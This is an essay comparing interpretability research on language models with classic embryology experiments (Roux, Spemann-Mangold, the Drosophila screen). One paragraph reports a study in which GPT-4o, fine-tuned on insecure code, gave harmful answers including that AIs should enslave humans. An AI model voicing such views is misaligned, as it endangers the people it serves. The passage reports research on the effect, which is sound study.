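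At the end of training the points form a long, thin body, which Wang and colleagues call the rainbow serpent because they coloured each token by one of eight types, including word beginnings, word endings, numbers, spaces and induction patterns. The serpent is long because tokens differ mostly along a single direction, the first principal component, which accounted for 98.81% of the variance at step 900 and still 95.19% at the end. A token's position along it depends on its average susceptibility across all 16 heads, so it mostly reflects whether the heads as a whole express or suppress the token. Any specialisation among the heads has to show up in the remaining 5% or so.

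### Stages of training

The pictures come from four moments in training, chosen to match stages that Jesse Hoogland and colleagues had already found in the same model. They tracked the complexity measure λ from the formula for Bayesian learning and placed the stage boundaries where its curve turns. λ depends on how freely the weights can change without affecting the loss. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give an example with two weights, u and v, and a loss of (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so only one direction affects it and λ is 1/2. If the loss were u² + v², both directions would affect it and λ would be 1.

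By step 900 the language model had learned which tokens commonly follow which, and it then learned longer patterns. The heads that copy information from the previous token began to form in the third stage, which ended at about step 9,000. The induction heads followed in the fourth stage, which ended at about step 17,500. Hoogland's group did not determine what mainly changes in the last stage, although that stage takes up almost two-thirds of training.

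Like an embryologist's stages, these depend on the network's state rather than its age. The four models that Wang and colleagues trained with different seeds reached the boundaries at slightly different steps, much as frog embryos of the same age can be at different stages. Average loss often shows little sign of such stages. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan et al., 2026) cites work in which the loss curve was smooth, and sudden gains in particular skills appeared only when the researchers separated the loss by type of example.

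The formation of induction heads is the best-known sudden change. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* describes a study of 34 transformers in which every model with more than one layer went through an abrupt transition after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just as induction heads formed. The reduction in loss that the models got from earlier text rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4.

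In Wang and colleagues' pictures, the serpent thickens as the induction circuit grows. At step 9,000 the induction tokens are still mixed with the others. By step 17,500 they have gathered along one side, the "belly", with word endings along the back. The direction from back to belly is roughly the second principal component, whose share of the variance among induction tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4% between the two checkpoints. The heads that earlier tests had identified as part of the circuit stand out in that component. Scores that measure induction more directly also changed mostly during the fourth stage. The pictures agree with other evidence about when and where the circuit formed, although in this case the researchers knew what to look for.

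Wang and colleagues had not expected the spaces to form a distinct structure, which they call the spacing fin. In this model, a space, a tab or a new line can be its own token. Early in training, these tokens are spread along the whole body. By step 9,000, a group of them has separated from the body, and it later rejoins, first at one end and then at the other, to form the fin. The tokens in the fin are spaces that follow other spaces. The number of preceding spaces increases toward the fin's outer edge, where some tokens follow hundreds of them.

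Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has developed a way to count spaces, possibly spread over many heads. They can't explain how it works, and they expect that the fin is prominent partly because of how their software splits up text. For now, the spacing fin is like an organ that an anatomist has drawn without knowing its function.

### Distorted maps and untrained networks

A flat picture of a 16-dimensional space must distort some distances. Seventeen points can all be the same distance from one another in 16 dimensions, but only three can in a plane. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that UMAP does not preserve large-scale distances and tends to make points look evenly spread when they are not. It can also show clusters that do not exist if it is set to use too few neighbours.

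They therefore redrew the pictures with anything from 15 neighbours to the equivalent of 8,000, and dismissed any pattern that did not appear in every version. They also varied how tightly UMAP could pack neighbouring points, and relied only on large features that depend on which points are close together. Finally, they checked the pictures against the original numbers. The growth of induction appears there without UMAP, both in the average susceptibility of each type of token and in the rise from 2.3% to 6.4%.

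The spacing fin is harder to confirm in this way. In a plot of the first three principal components, its tokens sit in a dense cluster inside the body, so whatever separates them must lie mainly in the other 13 components, which together hold only 1.6% of the variance. A small share of the variance can still matter, and the susceptibilities of spaces do change steadily as more spaces come before them. These checks make it unlikely that the fin is an artifact of UMAP, but they cannot show that the model counts spaces.

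A different worry is that a method might find orderly patterns in any network, even one that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders for this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with between 70 million and about 7 billion weights, and on untrained versions of those models. The untrained versions had either random numbers in place of the trained weights or the weights from before training.

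To judge the resulting features, a language model described what each one responded to, then used the description to decide which highlighted tokens in new examples really activated the feature. If it can do this well, the feature at least has a consistent and recognisable meaning. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, especially in the larger models. In a control that fed a trained network random noise in place of each token, the scores fell almost to chance.

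Heap and colleagues suspect that much of the order comes from the text. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare and has a clear meaning, and a random network may preserve enough of that pattern for a sparse autoencoder to pick it up. They did find that in trained networks, features from later layers were less likely to respond to just one token, whereas features from random networks stayed simple at every depth. Training seems to produce more abstract features, but the usual scores don't measure this.

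*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder but not the language model. One version reconstructed its inputs from fixed random directions, and another could move its directions only a little from their random starting points. The best of these versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal sparse autoencoders, and matched them when the researchers used features to edit the model's output. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while accounting for 71% of the variance.

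These results concern sparse autoencoders, which Wang and colleagues did not use. But their coloured types also come from the text, so the same question applies to the serpent. Their checkpoint at step 900 partly answers it. There, the same text and architecture produced a body with little separation by colour, so neither is enough to produce the final pattern. An untrained network would be a stricter control, because by step 900 the model had already learned common pairs of tokens.

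### The same measurements in larger models

Wang and colleagues name the size of their model as the main limitation. Several of them took part in a follow-up, *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which measured susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in a model with 14 million weights. It used UMAP only for illustration. To find clusters, the researchers linked each token to its nearest neighbours in the full space and looked for groups with low conductance, which is roughly

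links leaving the group ÷ all links of the group's members

A random group scores about 1, because nearly all its links lead outside.

The search found 510 clusters, most of which seem to have a single theme, such as months and seasons. An asterisk falls into different clusters depending on whether it means multiplication or marks text for emphasis, so the clusters depend on more than the identity of the token. The same groups of tokens still had conductance well below 1 in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. But a new search in the larger models found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, and the method has not yet been shown to work on the largest models.

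About half of the 510 clusters matched a feature from a sparse autoencoder. Gordon and colleagues take this as a sign that both methods find similar structure. The results on random networks weaken this evidence, because two methods can agree when both pick up regularities in the text.

Predicting something new is a harder test of a description. Biderman and colleagues complain that most research on network mechanisms remains descriptive and seldom asks why a mechanism developed. Researchers can make predictions using susceptibilities, which estimate how a model would change if some examples counted for more in training. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tested this on a reward model with 9 billion weights. Developers use reward models to score a chatbot's answers during training, and these models often give higher scores to answers that are long or heavily formatted.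 The researchers calculated which training examples should count for more or less, then trained the model again. On questions where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. As they had expected, it fell by 14 percentage points where style favoured the better answer. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

This is good evidence that susceptibilities can guide training. But the researchers were predicting test scores, so the result does not show that a cluster or a fin corresponds to a working part of the network.

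Ji and colleagues came closer to testing that, using measurements related to λ instead of susceptibilities. They studied 154 checkpoints of a model with a billion weights as it learned to close brackets in the right order. They found the components responsible by ablation, which means removing or neutralising a part to see what changes. Then they checked whether the shape of the loss around each component's weights would have identified the same ones. At the end of training, the two methods' rankings of the components agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64.

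During training, changes in one simple measure of that shape also tended to follow changes in a component's importance, with a typical correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was almost as high, at 0.50, when they compared each component with the typical component instead of with itself, so this measure mostly tracked when the whole model was changing. Other measures were better at singling out individual components. They also found that the usual way of making random changes to the weights, which susceptibilities also rely on, moved this model's weights so far that its predictions changed. When they repeated the final comparison on brackets in ordinary text, where they had not traced the circuit, the correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.16.

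## Removing and transplanting parts to find causes

Two structures can appear together without either causing the other, so embryologists looked for causes by changing one part of an embryo and comparing the result with an undisturbed embryo. Most of these changes, called perturbations, test whether a part is necessary or sufficient for an outcome. Removing a part tests whether it is necessary, meaning that the outcome does not appear without it. Transplanting a part tests whether it is sufficient, meaning that adding it produces the outcome where it would not otherwise have appeared.

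Whether a transplanted part is sufficient to produce an effect depends on the tissue around it. Gilbert (2000), in *Induction and Competence*, gives the example of the optic vesicle, a pouch of the early brain that becomes the retina. If a researcher moves it elsewhere under the outer layer of a frog embryo's head, the cells above it form a lens, but this doesn't happen if it is placed under the flank. Biologists call a tissue's ability to respond to a signal "competence".

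The optic vesicle's signal is instructive, because it determines what the cells become. A permissive signal only allows cells to develop in a way they were already prepared to. Many tissues need a surface containing the protein fibronectin before they can develop, but fibronectin does not affect which type of cell they produce. Removal alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of signal, since development fails without either. Gilbert describes a further test, proposed by the biologist Norman Wessells in 1977, of replacing the supposed cause with a different tissue. If the substitute works equally well, the outcome did not depend on anything specific to the original.

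### The dead cell in Roux's experiment

In 1888 Wilhelm Roux tested whether the cells of a frog embryo could develop independently. He waited until each egg had divided into two cells, then pierced one cell with a needle. The eggs either died or developed normally, so he heated the needle and held it in place longer. According to Kearl, in *Contributions to the Development of the Embryo*, this destroyed most of the eggs, but in a small percentage only the undamaged cell survived. That cell kept dividing and formed half an embryo. *Experimental Embryology* (1909) describes exact left or right halves that ended abruptly where the living tissue met the dead. Roux concluded that an embryo is a mosaic, in which each part has its own fate from the start.

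Hans Driesch agreed, and in 1891 he set out to confirm the result in sea urchins by separating the two cells instead of killing one. Shaking about a hundred embryos in a little seawater for five minutes yielded only about ten separated cells, so he repeated the process until he had roughly fifty. Thirty survived the first divisions, and they divided just as half an embryo would. Driesch expected them to become half larvae, but the next day he found complete larvae, smaller than normal, as Kearl recounts in *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development*.

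Either frogs differed from sea urchins, or the dead cell had affected the survivor. In 1910 Jesse McClendon repeated Driesch's result with frog embryos, so frog cells could also form whole bodies. Roux had tried to find out what a cell does alone, but his surviving cell was never alone. It was still attached to the remains of its partner, and it developed only its own half. (The animal matters too, since researchers who later tried Roux's operation on sea urchins did not get his result.)

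Roux correctly observed what a cell does beside a dead neighbour, but this did not show everything the cell could do. Roux replied that shaking had injured Driesch's cells and activated a predetermined plan for repair. This made his theory very hard to test, because both half embryos and whole ones could now support it.

Ablating part of a neural network can mislead in a similar way. The network still has to run, so the researcher must replace the missing component's output with some value, and later components respond to that value. Even zero can disrupt them. Suppose an attention head outputs 10.2 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 9.8 when it is singular, and a later component subtracts 10 and uses the remainder. The remainder is normally 0.2 or −0.2. If the researcher sets the head's output to zero, the remainder becomes −10, which is fifty times its normal size. The model may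 then fail at many tasks, and the head will look essential to all of them even though it only distinguishes singular from plural.

Replacing the output with its average, 10, would remove the information about number without this side effect. But an average can also be a value the component never produces, such as zero for a component that outputs 1 on half of all texts and −1 on the rest.

A third option, resampling, uses the component's output from another text. The network does produce this value, but the value carries information about the other text. If that text has a plural subject, the head now pushes the model towards a plural verb, and it may work against other heads that are still responding to a singular subject. All of these methods replace the component's output instead of simply removing it, so if they give very different results, the replacement value is probably causing some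 of the damage. Even when an ablation does no damage, the component may still matter, because other components can act as backups.

### The organizer graft

Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold transplanted tissue instead of killing it. *Organizing the Vertebrate Embryo* (Dawid, 2004) notes that people usually call their experiment the most famous in embryology.

Mangold performed the operations in 1921 and 1922 on newt embryos, mostly during gastrulation, when cells on the surface move inside through an opening called the blastopore. She used a fine pipette to punch a small disc from just above the opening, called the upper lip, and usually inserted it into another embryo at a spot where skin would normally form. As Spemann and Mangold (1924) explain in *Induction of Embryonic Primordia by Implantation of Organizers from a Different Species*, she then put the tissue she had removed from the host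 into the donor's wound to mark where the graft had come from.

Spemann already knew that most tissue at this stage has no such effect, because when he had exchanged future skin for future brain, each piece developed according to its new position. In 1918, however, he had moved a piece of the upper lip between embryos of the same species and seen a small second body begin to form. He could not tell which parts of it had grown from the graft and which from the host.

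Mangold solved this problem by using two species. The donor cells, from *Triton cristatus*, had no pigment, while those of the host, usually *Triton taeniatus*, were dark, so she could tell them apart under the microscope in every organ.

In the most complete case, the graft sank beneath the surface, and within a day two short folds appeared on the host's underside. When Mangold preserved the embryo about five days after the operation, it had a second body axis with a tail bud, ear vesicles, kidney ducts and a neural tube, the structure that becomes the brain and spinal cord. This second axis lacked eyes and the front of the brain. Its notochord, a supporting rod beneath the neural tube, consisted entirely of donor cells. The neural tube was made of host cells except for a narrow strip of donor cells along the floor of its rear two-thirds. The somites, blocks of tissue that later form muscle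 and vertebrae, contained both host and donor cells.

The most important finding was that host cells formed part of the neural tube. Those cells would normally have become skin, so the graft had changed their fate. Spemann and Mangold called the transplanted tissue an organizer.

The 1924 paper described six cases. *Continuity and change* (Gilbert, 2001) reports that the series eventually reached 275 transplants, and that 55 of the embryos survived. Of these, 28 had a prominent second neural axis, and 11 of those axes also had somites beside them. The graft was therefore sufficient to produce a second axis in some embryos, but it was far from reliable.

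Spemann and Mangold did not claim to know how the grafted organizer worked. It might only have started a second round of inward movement, after which everything else followed as in normal development, or it might have continued to direct the cells around it. They suggested crushing the organizer to destroy its structure, then testing whether it still had an effect.

### The search for the signal

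In 1932 Spemann's colleagues reported that dead organizer tissue could still make the outer layer of an embryo form brain tissue. This suggested that the signal was a chemical researchers could purify. But dead gut and boiled salamander egg also worked, and so did dead skin, even though living skin from the same stage did not.

The list of active substances soon became hard to explain. The Cambridge biologists C. H. Waddington and Joseph and Dorothy Needham found that ether extracts of adult newts were active and suspected a steroid. German researchers found that several acids worked, and another group proposed a protein. In 1936 Waddington's group found that even methylene blue, a synthetic dye, could make neural tissue form. No embryo contains methylene blue, so it could not be the natural signal.

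The experiments tested whether a substance was sufficient, and far too many were. Waddington, Needham and Jean Brachet suggested that the real signal might be present throughout the embryo in an inactive form, which would explain why killing ordinary tissue could release it. They couldn't check this because the natural signals were present in tiny amounts and the yolk in amphibian embryos interfered with purifying them. In 1939 Needham guessed that identifying them might take another fifty years.

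That guess was close. By the late 1980s biologists had a better test, because the outer layer of *Xenopus* embryos does not respond to the unspecific substances that had confounded the salamander experiments. They could also copy individual genes and inject RNA made from them into eggs.

Smith and Harland used embryos that ultraviolet light had left without an organizer or a neural tube. They injected batches of RNA made from many genes, kept the batches that restored the missing body axis, and divided those into smaller batches until they had single genes that worked. One was *noggin*, which embryos use in the upper lip and later in the notochord, where the organizer's signal should come from. In 1993 Smith and colleagues reported that the noggin protein could turn the outer layer into neural tissue without the organizer. Another group found a second protein, chordin, with a similar effect.

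In frogs, the organizer makes neural tissue by protecting cells in the outer layer from a signal that would otherwise turn them into skin. Biologists had assumed that the organizer sent a signal that made these cells neural. But the cells began to express neural genes with no organizer present when researchers separated them from one another. Adding BMP4, the protein that signals these cells to become skin, stopped them from doing so. The organizer protects cells from BMP4 through noggin and chordin, which block it.

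This may also explain the earlier confusion. If cells become neural whenever they fail to receive or respond to the skin signal, otherwise unrelated substances could all make cells neural by interfering with it.

The explanation fits some vertebrates better than others. In chicks, producing neural tissue requires a signal called FGF as well as the blocking of BMP signals, according to studies reviewed in *The response of early neural genes to FGF signaling*. *The Molecular Mechanism of Body Axis Induction in Lampreys* describes BMP in chicks as mainly helping to set the boundaries of the neural plate. Even in frogs, the embryo must also block a second family of signals, called Wnt, to form a head.

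### How much the signal specifies

In *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, the philosopher of biology Brett Calcott uses the organizer as an example of a cause that looked instructive and turned out to be permissive. For Calcott, the main issue is where the complexity comes from. A second body axis is very complex, so biologists expected the signal to contain complex instructions. But the signal was simple, so most of the information about how to build a body had to be in the responding cells, especially in their DNA.

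Calcott and colleagues had earlier measured how much control a cause gives over an effect:

control = uncertainty about the effect − uncertainty that remains after someone sets the cause

An on-off switch gives at most one bit of control. In the outer layer, high levels of BMP produce skin, low levels produce neural crest (cells that later spread through the body), and very low levels produce the central nervous system. Three levels with three results give at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Calcott doubts that this measure alone can define the difference between permissive and instructive causes, but it does show that such a signal can choose among a few fates while carrying too little information to describe a brain.

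By Gilbert's definition, a signal that changes what cells become is still instructive. Both descriptions can be right, because a signal can determine which organ forms while the responding cells determine how to build it. In 1932 Spemann and Oscar Schotté transplanted tissue from the flank of a frog embryo to the future mouth of a newt embryo. The newt's signals made the tissue form a mouth, but the tissue's own genes made it a frog's mouth. Newt tissue transplanted to the future mouth of a frog embryo likewise formed a newt's teeth.

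### Patching and steering a network

Activation patching is the closest equivalent to a graft. A researcher runs a network on one text, saves an internal value, and copies it into the same place while the network processes another text. Suppose the two texts ask for the capital of the state containing Dallas and the state containing Oakland. The researcher subtracts the model's score for "Sacramento" from its score for "Austin", and gets 4 for the Dallas text and −2 for the Oakland text. If copying one value from the Dallas run into the Oakland run raises the result from −2 to 2.5, the patch has restored

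(2.5 − (−2)) ÷ (4 − (−2)) = 75%

of the difference. The value is therefore sufficient for most of the change, at least in this context. Copying in the other direction tests how much the Dallas answer depends on it.

Steering adds a chosen pattern of activity to the network, whatever text it is processing. This is more like adding noggin to a dish than moving a piece of tissue. Mangold's grafts were alive and continued to develop, whereas a patch or a steering pattern is a set of numbers.

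Changing a network can also release behaviour that the change does not specify. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, further training on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to a selection of questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, including the claim that AIs should enslave humans. The examples contained no such opinions, so the model must have drawn on things it had learned before. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The trigger was therefore fairly specific, but a specific trigger can still be permissive, meaning that it releases a behaviour without determining its content.

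Researchers can test whether a patch supplies content by varying the patch and checking whether the result changes to match. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), using the "Texas" features in the Dallas question. When they replaced these with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", and with Georgia features it answered "Atlanta". A switch that only triggered one stored answer could not produce both. With all 50 US states to choose from, such a patch could give up to log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits of control over the answer. The rest of the network still supplied the knowledge of each state's capital, much as the transplanted frog tissue supplied the form of the mouth.

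Researchers should also try substitutes for the patch or steering pattern, such as random patterns of the same strength. Methylene blue worked without the property that was supposed to explain its success, and so did the partly random sparse autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues used to edit a model's output. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses. It also matters whether the model produces the pattern by itself in the relevant situation, because adding a pattern can change behaviour even if the model never normally uses it.

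Another control is to change the system that receives the signal. Some mutant rats have no lenses because they lack a working copy of the gene Pax6, and researchers wanted to know whether the defect was in the signal or the response. A lens formed when they combined the outer layer of a normal head with a mutant's optic vesicle, but not when they combined a mutant's outer layer with a normal optic vesicle, so the defect was in the response.

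Researchers can make similar combinations with networks. Biderman and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Huang's group that copied internal values between models to investigate how they recite memorised text. More than half of the interventions that produced memorised tokens relied only on components for general language ability. Much of what looked like stored text therefore depended on abilities the models also used for other text.

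### Intervening during training

Embryologists disturbed embryos that were still growing, so the rest of the embryo could respond. Most interpretability researchers disturb networks that have finished training, whose weights stay fixed and cannot adjust to the damage. Their experiments can show what a model's output depends on now, but not what caused a structure to form.

Removing a part can also give the wrong impression of its importance. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra points out that removing even a vestigial part may do damage because it has become entangled with the rest of the network. A part may also seem unimportant at the end of training although the network needed it earlier to reach its final state. She compares such a part to webbing that lets an animal glide before its descendants evolve wings.

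The timing of an ablation matters for induction heads too. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models relied less on these heads as they memorised how to do each task. Removing the heads early in training could therefore lead to a different conclusion from removing them later.

Some neurons in networks that classify images respond strongly to only one type of object, such as cats. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that when researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, the network performed better. This is another reason not to assume that a network needs a neuron just because the neuron responds selectively.

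In 2024 Angelica Chen, Saphra and colleagues reported a similar experiment on grammar. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. In "the bird builds nests", one of its attention heads links the hidden word "builds" to its subject, "bird", and another links it to its object, "nests". Earlier researchers had noticed this syntactic attention pattern and found that removing the heads responsible did more damage than removing others. That suggested the finished model used the pattern, but not that the pattern had helped it learn grammar.

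Chen's group first compared 25 fully trained models that differed in their random seeds. Models with a stronger pattern were not noticeably better at grammar or predicting words. But all the models had the pattern to some degree, and the differences may have been too small to matter, so the comparison did not rule out a connection between the pattern and these abilities. The group then followed three training runs from beginning to end. The pattern appeared abruptly after about 20,000 steps, as the loss fell sharply, and scores on grammar tests jumped soon afterwards.

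The order suggested that the attention pattern helped the model learn grammar, but something else could have caused both changes. So the researchers altered the loss to reward or penalise attention between grammatically related words. When they encouraged the pattern, both it and the improvement in grammar came earlier. When they suppressed it, the sudden rise did not occur and grammar stayed poor throughout training.

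This is much better evidence than an ablation of the finished model, because the researchers changed how the pattern developed and the model's grammar changed with it in both directions. But it does not settle whether the pattern is instructive or permissive. The attention heads might carry the grammatical information the model needs (instructive), or their appearance might allow other components to start learning it (permissive). The penalty could also have harmed grammar directly by discouraging the model from using related words at all, though the experiment in which the pattern formed early makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

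Neither permanent change improved the model's overall word prediction, but briefly suppressing the pattern at the start of training did. The effect of the intervention therefore depended on when it happened.

Unlike Spemann, interpretability researchers can start two training runs with the same weights and the same order of data, then change only one thing. No embryologist could compare a grafted newt with an exact copy without the graft. However, each experiment on a large model may require the compute for another training run.

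Some recent work intervenes during training to control what a model learns. Wang, Donoway and Murfet did this in 2026 by reweighting training examples. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues developed in 2024, updates only a chosen part of the network on selected examples. If the method works, what the model learns from those examples stays mostly in that part, which developers can remove later. This avoids some of the difficulty of finding a skill that has spread through a finished network, but developers have to decide in advance what they may want to remove.

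In *Deep Ignorance* (2026), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the data before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtering did not noticeably harm the models' unrelated abilities, and they remained poor at the subject even after up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text. But they could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it, so they remained competent, in the embryologist's sense, to respond to it.

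## Testing every part, and the backups that hide a part's role

Experiments like Spemann and Mangold's can only test parts that someone has thought to test. To find causes that nobody suspects, a researcher can break the parts of a system one after another and see which breakages matter. Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus did roughly this with the genes of the fruit fly *Drosophila* in 1979 and 1980, work that won them a share of the 1995 Nobel Prize.

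### The fly screen

At the time, biologists estimated that a fly embryo contained 10,000 to 50,000 kinds of RNA and had no obvious way to study single animal genes. *From Molecular Patterns to Morphogenesis* (Wieschaus, 1995) explains why a complete search still looked possible. Earlier experiments suggested that a fly needs only about 5,000 genes to survive in a laboratory, and that one working copy of most genes is enough. Flies inherit two copies, one from each parent, so a healthy fly can carry a broken copy and pass it on.

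Nüsslein-Volhard and Wieschaus treated flies with a chemical that damages DNA at random. They bred a single descendant carrying one treated chromosome to produce brothers and sisters with the same damage. When these siblings mated, about a quarter of their eggs inherited the damaged chromosome from both parents and so had no working copy of the broken gene. The researchers compared the cuticles of these embryos with those of their healthy siblings. The cuticle is the larva's outer covering, where rows of tiny hairs and teeth mark each segment.

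In about a year, with the help of two colleagues, they established 26,978 such family lines. These carried 18,136 mutations that killed the animal at some stage of its life. Of those, 4,332 killed it before it hatched, and only 580 visibly changed the embryo's form. To count the genes affected by the 580 mutations, the researchers crossed lines with each other. If two mutations are in different genes, an embryo that inherits one from each parent still has a working copy of each gene and develops normally. If the embryo is defective, the mutations are probably in the same gene. The 580 mutations affected 139 genes, few enough to study one by one.

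If mutations fall at random, with an average of m per gene, then

share of genes missed = e^(−m)

The 18,136 lethal mutations were spread over about 5,000 essential genes, an average of about 3.6 per gene, so the search should have missed only about 3% of those genes. This assumes that every gene was equally easy to hit, which was not quite true. Twenty of the 139 genes turned up only once, about twice as many as equal chances would give.

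Nüsslein-Volhard and Wieschaus (1980), in *Mutations affecting segment number and polarity in Drosophila*, described 15 genes that affect the pattern of segments. They sorted them into three classes by what was wrong with the mutants:

- Gap mutants lack one large, continuous stretch of the body.
- Pair-rule mutants lack a piece of the pattern at intervals of two segments.
- Segment-polarity mutants lack part of every segment, and some have a duplicate of another part in its place.

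The embryo therefore organises its segments at three scales: the whole egg, a unit two segments long, and the single segment.

Nobody could have predicted the pair-rule mutants from normal embryos, because nothing visible marks a unit of two segments. Surgery would not have revealed this unit either, since nobody can cut out every second segment before the segments exist. Random mutation also required no guess about the kind of molecule involved, and wrong guesses about this had delayed the search for the organizer's signal for decades. By 1995 biologists had isolated about 75 of the 139 genes. More than half of those isolated seemed to make transcription factors, and most of the others made signals or the receptors that detect them.

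### Genes the screen could not find

The mutations were random, but researchers chose which mutants to keep. Wieschaus recalls that he and Nüsslein-Volhard examined embryos together at a microscope with two sets of eyepieces and often disagreed about what they saw. Both were mainly interested in the body's overall pattern, so they would have discarded a mutant whose only defects were in the finer details of its cells. Screening many lines also limits how closely researchers can examine each one. *Drosophila* researchers who later screened thousands of lines for faulty nerve wiring had to work at low magnification and could not find subtle defects, according to *Systematic Screening of Drosophila Deficiency Mutations for Embryonic Phenotypes*.

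The screen also missed genes whose products the mother supplies. A fly loads her eggs with RNA and protein made from her own genes, and an embryo with a broken gene can often live on that supply until after it hatches. *The iBeetle large-scale RNAi screen reveals gene functions for insect development* describes a screen in flour beetles that reduced both the mother's supply and the embryo's own. Of the genes the beetles needed to survive, 58% were needed before hatching, compared with 20% in the fly screens.

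Another group of missing genes controls the shape of cells. When researchers injected fly embryos with a drug that blocks all new RNA, the embryos became abnormal about an hour earlier than any of the 139 mutants did, so they had to be using other genes by then. Wieschaus and colleagues looked for these genes by removing whole stretches of chromosome, so a few crosses covered the entire genome. Seven regions accounted for the early defects. The three genes they had isolated from these regions by 1995 make proteins associated with the cell's internal skeleton, and none of the three encodes a transcription factor.

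The screen probably missed some genes because the embryo has other ways to do the same job. The cells that will form muscle move inside the embryo by folding inward. Embryos without a working *folded gastrulation* gene make this fold late and unevenly, but the cells still end up inside. Wieschaus suspects that an embryo relies on single genes to determine a cell's fate, which keeps the decision unambiguous, and on several overlapping mechanisms to carry it out. If so, the screen was well suited to finding the genes that determine fate but likely to miss those that carry it out.

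### Searching a network automatically

Interpretability researchers also search for important parts without deciding beforehand which ones they expect. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, review the main methods. Automated Circuit Discovery, from 2023, removes connections from a network and keeps those whose removal noticeably changes its behaviour. Edge attribution patching is a faster method that estimates the effects:

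estimated effect = slope of the output × change in the connection's value

A computer can calculate the slopes for all connections at once, much as it does in training, without a separate run for each one. An estimate based on a slope can be badly wrong if the output does not change in proportion to the connection's value.

As in the fly screen, the results depend on what the researchers score. They have to choose a behaviour and a set of texts that show it, so the search will miss any component that matters only for something else.

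A more serious problem arises when two parts can do the same job. Suppose a network scores 100 on some task as long as either part A or part B works. Removing A costs nothing, removing B costs nothing, and removing both costs all 100 points. The interaction between them is

cost of removing both − cost of removing A − cost of removing B = 100 − 0 − 0 = 100

Testing one part at a time would suggest that neither A nor B matters, however often someone repeats the test. A search that permanently deletes connections as it goes would delete A, because removing it changes nothing, and then keep B as indispensable. The resulting circuit would contain only one of the two, and which one would depend on the order of the search.

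Testing every pair would solve the problem, but 1,000 parts form 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs. At the fly screen's rate of about 27,000 lines a year, testing them would take more than 18 years. A computer running one test per second would finish in under six days, but would need more than five years to test all 166 million groups of three parts. The 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet form about 450 trillion pairs.

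Geneticists avoid most of these tests by starting with an animal that already has one defect and looking for second mutations that make the defect worse or better. If A is already broken, breaking each of the other 999 parts once is enough to find B. *Modeling congenital disease and inborn errors of development in Drosophila melanogaster* reports that these "modifier screens" have found genes that adjust a signalling pathway and some that the pathway cannot work without.

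A researcher can restore a part of a network as easily as remove it, which allows another shortcut. If A and B are both damaged, restoring either one brings the score from 0 back to 100. A researcher who started with a fully damaged network and restored one part at a time would therefore find both in 1,000 tests. Restoration alone would miss pairs in which both parts are necessary, since restoring only one does nothing. Gong and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Hang Chen's group that combines removal with restoration for this reason.

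### Fish that compensate for a mutation

A screen starts from visible defects, so it can find only genes whose loss causes one. Once biologists could disable a gene of their choice, they often saw no effect, as *Fish mutant, where is thy phenotype?* (Balciunas, 2018) discusses. Even in the fly, only about 43% of genes are known to cause any defect when mutated. Some of the other genes may matter only outside the laboratory, but some have backups.

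A backup may already be present before a part is lost. In zebrafish, extra *smyd1a* can make up for the loss of the related muscle gene *smyd1b*, but *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart* notes that the fish do not increase their expression of *smyd1a* when *smyd1b* is missing. In other cases the organism responds to the mutation. Geneticists first reported this in yeast in 1969, according to *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017).

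Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, found an example in the zebrafish gene *egfl7*, which is active in blood vessels. Researchers had seen severe blood vessel defects in fish treated with morpholinos, synthetic molecules that temporarily stop cells from making a protein from the gene's RNA. But when Rossi and colleagues disabled the gene permanently, fewer than 5% of the fish had brain haemorrhages, and the rest looked normal. The mutants grew into fertile adults.

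If the morpholino was doing its damage by harming something other than *egfl7*, it should have harmed the mutants as well. Rossi and colleagues injected it into a mixed group of embryos, about a quarter of which were expected to be mutants, and picked out 32 with damaged vessels. Only 3 of these were mutants, compared with the 8 expected by chance. At half the dose, only 1 of 42 embryos with damaged vessels was a mutant. So most of the damage came from the loss of *egfl7*, and something was protecting the mutants.

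The researchers then measured more than 6,000 proteins. Only one, Emilin3a, clearly differed between mutant and normal embryos. It was more than five times as abundant in the mutants, and it shares an important region with the Egfl7 protein. Emilin3a levels did not rise in embryos treated with the morpholino. When the researchers injected RNA for related proteins along with the morpholino, many embryos escaped the circulation defects.

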